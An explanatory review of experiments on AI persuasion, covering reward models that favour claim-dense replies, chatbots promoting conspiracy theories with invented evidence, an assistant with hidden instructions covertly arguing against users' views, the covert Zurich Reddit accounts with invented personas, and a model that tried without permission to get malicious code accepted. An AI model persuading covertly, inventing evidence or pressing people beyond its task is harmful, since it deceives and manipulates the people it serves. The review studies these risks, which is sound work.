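The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best. Each conversation's prediction was based only on other conversations, so that lucky results would not distort the estimate. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, the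 effect was 26.1 points.

These participants were paid to take the survey, and expressing an opinion on a rating scale had no consequences for them. Later trials have measured donations, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), and followed people's political views over eight weeks.

### More claims and less accuracy

The prompts and models that persuaded best also tended to produce the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in total. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

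The researchers call this density of information a key mechanism of persuasion. Random assignment shows that the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone, length and apparent confidence of the replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so it could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

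The number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect. For the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have selected for something else as well, perhaps claims that answered the participant's own objections.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers independently rated 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the later models.

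Accuracy problems were worst in those later models. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the prompt lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy much less, by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models.

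For example, 25 claims at 62% accuracy include about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims at 78% include about 8 and 2. A participant who gets the longer list therefore sees nearly twice as many true claims but more than four times as many false ones. One plausible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model gives the best-known evidence first and, when it has to continue, adds figures and studies that it cannot reproduce reliably.

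Hackenburg and colleagues write that methods which increased persuasion "also systematically decreased factual accuracy." The trade-off is strong for the information prompt and for the newest models in the study, but their results include exceptions. Among the open models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the third experiment, selection made the commercial models 0.80 points more persuasive without a significant change in accuracy. SFT improved the accuracy of the Llama models by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive.

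### Whether false claims did the persuading

If false claims persuade better than true ones, rewarding a model for persuasion directly trains it to make false claims. If false claims appear only because the model makes many claims, a developer might be able to remove them without making the model less persuasive. The researchers tested this by giving the largest Llama model a version of the information prompt with an instruction to use made-up information. Its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points, and its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher.

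This is useful evidence but a weak test, because the instruction barely changed the model's behavior. A fall of 2.5 percentage points is about one extra false claim in 40. It doesn't show what would happen if a model lied skillfully and invented most of its evidence.

A second analysis compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost no increase (0.30 points less). Inaccurate claims were also associated with less persuasion than accurate ones in the other experiments, although the difference was not always significant.

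These figures could still mislead because they compare whole systems. A weak model may both make more mistakes and write less convincingly, which would make its mistakes look unpersuasive. But neither analysis found evidence that falsehood itself helped persuade people, and together they suggest it was a by-product.

The distinction matters less for training than it may seem, because a reward based only on changed opinions doesn't penalize errors. Such a reward can favor long lists of claims whether or not the claims are true. Meta's reward for clicks didn't penalize errors either.

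### Requiring accurate claims

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to use only accurate information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tried this on a subject where the facts mostly favor one side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant thought the government might be controlling people's behavior with chemical trails from aircraft. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

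| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, even though an automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no noticeable difference. The study had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but earlier experiments of the same kind found almost no change in such groups.

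With the rule, the rise in belief shrank by about two thirds, while the model remained roughly as effective at refuting the theories. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the others, the model promoted the theory but had only 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had without the rule.

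Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but by their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. If every conversation had been as persuasive as the compliant ones, belief would have risen by roughly 8 points, so weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the reduction. The conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory account for the other 3 or so.

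The size of the benefit depends on what the rule replaced. The other prompts explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, and the new one both removed this permission and required accuracy. Adding the rule to an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention lying may bring a smaller improvement. The researchers also label this part of the work exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

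Even true claims can mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points without the rule and by 5.1 with it. For example, a model could list secret programs that a government really ran and leave out the evidence against the theory under discussion. Every statement would pass a fact-check, but the listener would end up with a false belief. A reward that penalizes false claims one at a time would miss some of the deception.

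### Elections and differences between models

Political campaigns are a harder case because a fact-checker can test claims about a candidate but not whether people should vote for that candidate. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads typically do.

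The models made inaccurate claims despite instructions to remain truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai report that the models were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, and suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. An accuracy instruction can't supply facts that a model lacks, so models given the same instruction may still provide one side's voters with worse information than the other's.

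Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they reported preferences and intentions instead of casting votes. The results are good evidence that a conversation can change what people tell researchers about a candidate, but they don't show how many votes a campaign could win with a chatbot.

Differences between models can matter more than the wording of an accuracy rule. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. The first three raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and people who talked to it lowered their belief by 14 points on average. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Newer models may behave differently, but GPT-5.2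 shows that a capable model can resist this kind of instruction without an extra rule in the prompt.

Of the three models that usually complied, Claude raised belief the most, although it made the fewest false claims. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that falsehoods aren't what persuades people, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question.

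Users' ratings would not have exposed the deception in the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed. Participants rated the model's arguments for conspiracy theories 4.1 out of 5 and its arguments against them 3.8. They also found the model more informative and cooperative, and no more biased, when it promoted a theory. The choice of topics may explain some of this. Each participant had named a theory they found partly credible, so a model that supported it was agreeing with what they already suspected.

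People's willingness to share a theory in public changed differently from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and the increase could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A chatbot trained on changes in belief might therefore influence what people post much less than one would expect from its reward.

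Corrections also worked well. Before leaving the study, everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory learned that it might have used false information, and then talked to a second model that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Most people misled by a chatbot outside a study could not expect such a correction, which came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the participant had just read.

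## Persuasive chatbots tested on real actions and in everyday use

Campaigns and charities want people to act as well as change their opinions, and they usually can't pay their audience to listen. Two studies measured donations or signatures, and a third gave people a persuasive chatbot to use in everyday life.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose views the persuaders tried to change. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. A website then matched each participant at random with a human persuader, a chatbot arguing for the policy, or a chatbot discussing something nonpolitical. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants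 then rated their agreement again.

The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a tournament for 1,154 crowdworkers and invited roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies everyone would argue about. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The best persuaders in each group except the ordinary crowdworkers could win up to £1,000.

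| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion change, in points | Chatbots' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowdworkers from the tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | saw the policies a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

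The chatbots moved opinions by about 13 points. They ran on commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers prompted them to use facts and evidence but did not train them to persuade.

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and improved on their earlier performance by 1.0 point, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

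The format favored the chatbots because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared passages or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the participants, so the results don't show how persuasive a friend would be.

### Speed and the number of claims

The chatbots wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers made some chatbots write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. This lowered their effect by 4.2 points and eliminated their lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Assignment was random, so this is strong evidence that speed and length together produced the lead.

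The researchers think the extra text made the chatbots more persuasive because it contained more factual claims. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The debaters' results fit this explanation less well. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. Even after coaching, they made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted chatbots but were just as persuasive. If tripling the chatbots' claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points, making 5 claims instead of 12 should have made the debaters about 3 points less persuasive. They must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing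 claims that suited the listener.

The restrictions changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the restricted chatbots' arguments about 12 points weaker and said they learned about 12 points less, as the explanation predicts. But they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, each by 6 to 7 points. Having to wait a minute and a half for a short answer may weaken an argument regardless of its content.

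Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, whereas inaccurate claims had added almost nothing in the 2025 training experiments. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

Most of the opinion change had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after a median of 10 months. Among the conversations they could follow up, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

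The team published 24 example conversations and kept the rest private under a UK AI Security Institute policy. The reasons included personal data and the risk that someone could use conversations labeled with their effects to train a persuasive model, as the 2025 experiments had done.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

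Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the chatbot and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. That makes the chatbot about three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the chatbot and the canvassers is more reliable (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

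Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. Giving away part of a newly received bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no lasting effect of either the chatbot or the canvassers.

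Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign a petition on a separate website. Signing was free but required giving the campaign a name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

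The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports the second result as a rise from about 21% to about 40%. His article covers the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. Neither experiment included a leaflet or a human campaigner for comparison, so the gain may partly come from simply hearing about the petition.

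The best methods for changing opinions were not the best for getting signatures, which is the more important result for anyone training a model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts in the second experiment. Asking the model for facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. A reward model trained on changes of opinion, like the one in the 2025 experiments, could therefore select the wrong replies for a petition drive.

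The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. The coefficients were 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second. With so few points, these figures are imprecise. The second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

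One likely reason for the mismatch is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. People who already support a petition don't need many more facts, but they may not sign until someone asks them to.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

All of these participants had agreed to sit through a conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes what happened when a chatbot had to wait for its opportunity. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups at random:

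- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without those instructions.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

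The researchers chose UBI because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations, but participants chose most of the topics themselves.

After eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the assistant argued (interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved attitudes 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). To express this in votes, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum. Stealth persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

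### Rare exposure and weak messages

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to mention UBI. The subject came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% of the group would have taken 11 more weeks.

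A mention didn't always amount to an argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. The average effect is then the effect per person reached multiplied by the share reached:

0.034 ≈ 0.068 × 0.51

This assumes that the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation. If the assistant had reached everyone with the same kind of message, the effect would have doubled to 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of about two from rare exposure with a factor of about five from weaker persuasion of the people reached.

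Brevity probably explains part of that weakness. In a typical stealth conversation, the assistant's sentences that mentioned UBI added up to only 54 words, about a quarter of the 212 in the open one (both figures are medians). In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and secretly told the assistant to defend it. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to an assistant that gave a balanced account, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion was evidently more effective when the whole conversation was about the topic being promoted.

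Timing also favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while some of the stealth messages were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers dropped a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. If it had faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as opinion changes did in the 2025 experiments, it would also have been about 0.14.

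The researchers also looked for signs that more exposure led to more persuasion. They divided participants into thirds by how often their earlier conversations would have offered an opening for persuasion. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

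A company that told its assistant to argue more often would risk annoying its users. Even with the restrained instructions, the stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations). They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the payments gave them a reason to continue.

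Training for user approval could discourage open persuasion too. The researchers generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received a stealth reply, then scored both replies with a reward model trained on human preferences. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs.

### The dispute over real-world influence

The field researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible by now, and sees no evidence of such effects.

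Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a better argument does not reduce.

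People don't talk to chatbots about politics very often. The field researchers cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Elections and voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Still, at that rate, every 100 million conversations would include 10,000 such requests.

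The field experiment is weak evidence about people who seek out an argument, because it tested brief asides in conversations about something else. If about one user in ten had chosen to have the open conversation, and had been as easy to persuade as the participants, the average effect across all users would have matched that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion on everyone. On the referendum question, one in twenty would have been enough. But those who volunteer might be harder to persuade, since people interested in politics tend to have firmer views.

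According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and users of X ask the chatbot Grok to settle political arguments. Linch points to the covert University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, where the AI accounts changed more minds than 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, they placed it only around the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, and the Zurich accounts used invented personal histories to persuade people. But the comparison shows that a controlled test can also understate how persuasive a model is with people who want to hear the other side, especially when the model lies.

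A survey about policy wouldn't capture some kinds of influence, such as persuading one well-placed person, which can matter more than shifting average opinion by a point. The AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It also describes an incident in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without permission, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

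Tadepalli's argument from silence is also weaker for small political effects than for large ones. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a chatbot that moved a national vote by one point could easily go unnoticed. The argument does count against the idea that AI is already moving millions of votes.

Better models could produce different results. Most participants in the field experiment used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, which was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 5 in a separate test. After one open conversation about UBI, DeepSeek moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. The researchers also used only a prompt and did not train either model to persuade.

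Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader, giving more weight to its apparently limited influence in the world than to the experiments. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), he argues that AI could soon be more persuasive than the best humans. Based on the field experiment's figures, a model twice as persuasive per person reached would still have moved average attitudes by only about 0.07 standard deviations. To move them much further, the model would also have to get people to talk about the subject, which neither the contests with debaters nor the petition experiments tested.

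## Sales pitches, campaign messages and posts trained on simulated audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants to build their reward model. Using a language model as the audience is much cheaper because simulated shoppers or voters can read thousands of messages in an afternoon. However, they may react differently from real people.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences to test whether training a model to beat its competitors also makes it less honest. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to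 the source.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people. Each simulated person read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. The two sample personas that El and Zou print are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and the simulated shoppers choosing between electronic products apparently included such characters.

### Learning from winners and from comments

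El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a form of rejection sampling, the model writes two drafts for each product, candidate or article, and the audience votes between them. The model then learns to imitate the winning draft and the reasoning it wrote before that draft. As with Meta's pairs of ads, both drafts are about the same subject, so the subject's popularity can't affect the comparison.

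The other method, text feedback, adds a second exercise in which the model learns to predict what each audience member wrote about the two drafts. Training lowers

−log P(winning draft) − λ × (sum of log P(comment) over the 20 audience members)

with λ set to 1. A vote shows only which pitch won, while a comment may explain that the shopper liked the mention of battery life and disliked the exclamation marks. By this formula, the model practices 20 comments for every winning pitch.

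El and Zou measured success by comparing each trained model with its untrained version on the test items. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the votes instead of 50%. Averaged over the two models, rejection fine-tuning produced gains of 3.2 points in sales, 3.3 in elections and 4.1 on social media, and text feedback produced gains of 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0. Choosing the better of two drafts is a mild form of selection, so small gains are unsurprising. Qwen's sales pitches improved by only 0.1 and 0.5 points.

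Text feedback may work partly by teaching a model to write in the style that GPT-4o-mini, which simulates the audience, prefers. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may prefer texts in its own style. When they trained GPT-4o-mini to write for the same 20 personas, text feedback did worse than rejection fine-tuning. In sales it gained 6.4 points, compared with 8.1 for rejection fine-tuning, and on social media it lost 1.0 point, compared with a gain of 1.7. That would be expected if the comments mainly reflect the audience model's own habits, which GPT-4o-mini already has, but a few comparisons can't establish this.

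### The check with human shoppers

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

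The result is good evidence that some of the gain transferred to people, but it is less certain than the published p-value of 0.00016 implies. That calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although they concern only 49 products and up to 19 people judged each pair. If the share preferring the trained text varied between products with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 63% instead of 53% to 59%. The close match with the simulated audience is therefore partly luck. El and Zou also tested only one of the six combinations of model and task, and the test did not involve actual purchases.

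The participants saw the two descriptions but not the original product information, so they couldn't notice an invented feature. One trained pitch for a Garmin watch case promised "soft and flexible silicone material," although the source didn't mention silicone. A shopper who wanted silicone would reasonably have preferred that pitch. The choices in this test also weren't affected by real customers' ability to read the label, return the product and leave a bad review.

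### Side effects in relative and absolute terms

El and Zou checked for side effects by having the larger GPT-4o compare each text with its source and answer a yes-or-no question about it. The table shows the share of test texts GPT-4o flagged before and after text feedback. The last column comes from a repeat of the whole experiment in which each audience member was described only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home.

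| Behavior | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% | +22% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +9% | +17% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
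| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% | −4% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% | +2% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

According to the study's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. That rise is from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 before training to 27 after. GPT-4o judged the texts three times. In two rounds it flagged as many pitches before training as after, so the whole increase comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after.

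The largest figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is better supported. Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts to 49, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its disinformation rate also rose with the second audience, from 2.70% to 4.79%. But Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more votes, so training for likes doesn't always increase disinformation. After text feedback, both models had rates of about 5%, which suggests that training may have moved them toward a similar style of post from opposite directions.

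Selection by the audience can't easily explain Qwen's increase either. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented figure, and such a draft beats its rival every time, then 3.3% of the winning drafts contain one. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would reach 3.3% at most, yet Qwen reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning alone. Posts with invented figures surely didn't win every time, so fine-tuning itself may have made the model more likely to invent figures. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would have shown how much of the increase came from choosing drafts by votes, but El and Zou didn't include this comparison. The same doubt applies to Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose even though the pitches hardly won any more votes.

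Populism was the most consistent side effect, rising in all eight combinations of two models, two training methods and two audiences. Misrepresentation also rose in all eight, but so few texts were flagged that the size of the increase is very uncertain. The other results depended on the audience. With the demographic profiles, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to many kinds of people, while the other behaviors may appeal to people with particular worldviews that the biographies included and the profiles left out.

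### What GPT-4o counted as a violation

The labels in the table cover narrower behaviors than their names suggest. To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether a text contained numbers that were not in the source. It flagged a post about a bombing in Quetta for giving the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The same check would flag a correct figure from outside the source but miss a false accusation that contained no number.

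To detect populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people," which are a surface attribute of the text. El and Zou treat such language as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but many politicians talked this way long before language models existed.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, El and Zou labeled 100 texts by hand, 20 for each of the five questions. The F1 scores were between 0.89 and 0.91 for four questions and 0.75 for unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten real cases. For misrepresentation, it identified eight of the ten real cases and flagged none of the ten honest pitches.

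This check was too small for behaviors that occur in 1% or 2% of texts. With no false alarms in ten honest pitches, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Even a 1% rate would produce about ten flags in 1,024 honest pitches, as many as GPT-4o found in Qwen's pitches before training. Checking all of the few dozen flagged sales pitches by hand would have taken little extra work and been much more informative.

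Small increases can still matter if they are real. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would add 3,200 misleading pitches per million. El and Zou also worry about a race to the bottom. If one seller gains customers with a trained model, its rivals will train theirs, and each seller may end up with the same market share it had before but less honest advertising. The experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it, because the models never trained in response to each other over several rounds.

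El and Zou ran into an existing safeguard when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on campaign messages through OpenAI's service. The company rejected that job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) continues this line of research and looks for ways to reduce the side effects. It also relies on simulated listeners and doesn't test whether the behavior changes occur in larger models.

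### A small model trained against one listener

El and Zou trained their models by imitation. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with only three billion weights to win arguments against a simulated listener.

They based the setup on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a product suits 30% of a shop's customers, and customers buy it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to suit them. If the shop reveals nothing, nobody buys. If it tells every customer the truth, 30% buy. But the shop can also adopt a policy, known to everyone, of recommending the product to all the customers it suits and to three in seven of the others. It then recommends the product to 60% of customers, half of whom it suits,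 so all 60% buy. The theory's main constraint is that

average belief after the message = belief before the message

because a rational listener who knows the policy can't be fooled on average. Here, 60% of customers end up 50% confident and 40% end up certain that the product doesn't suit them, which averages to the original 30%.

In the experiments, the persuader argued for a claim taken from human debates, for example that seatbelt laws exist mainly to raise money from fines. The listener, a fixed copy of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the reward was the increase in this rating. Cheng and You trained the persuader with PPO and GRPO on about 2,700 examples and evaluated it on 475.

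Over three rounds of argument, the model's average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, an improvement equal to about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a single round it barely changed, rising from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the same listener by 1.27 points over three rounds.

The choice of listener affected the results more than the training did. Before training, the small model moved a Mistral 7B listener by 1.34 points, over six times as much as it moved the Llama listener. PPO raised the effect on Mistral to 1.67 points, but raised the effect on a Qwen listener only from 0.80 to 0.86. The training therefore carried over to listeners not used in it, but by very different amounts. An experimenter who chose Mistral as the listener would report a far more persuasive model than one who chose Llama.

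Nobody tested the trained model on people, but Cheng and You asked 45 people to review conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener. The reviewers considered the direction of the listener's opinion change reasonable in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the round. This shows that the listener's reactions looked plausible to the reviewers, but not that the same arguments would have changed the reviewers' own opinions.

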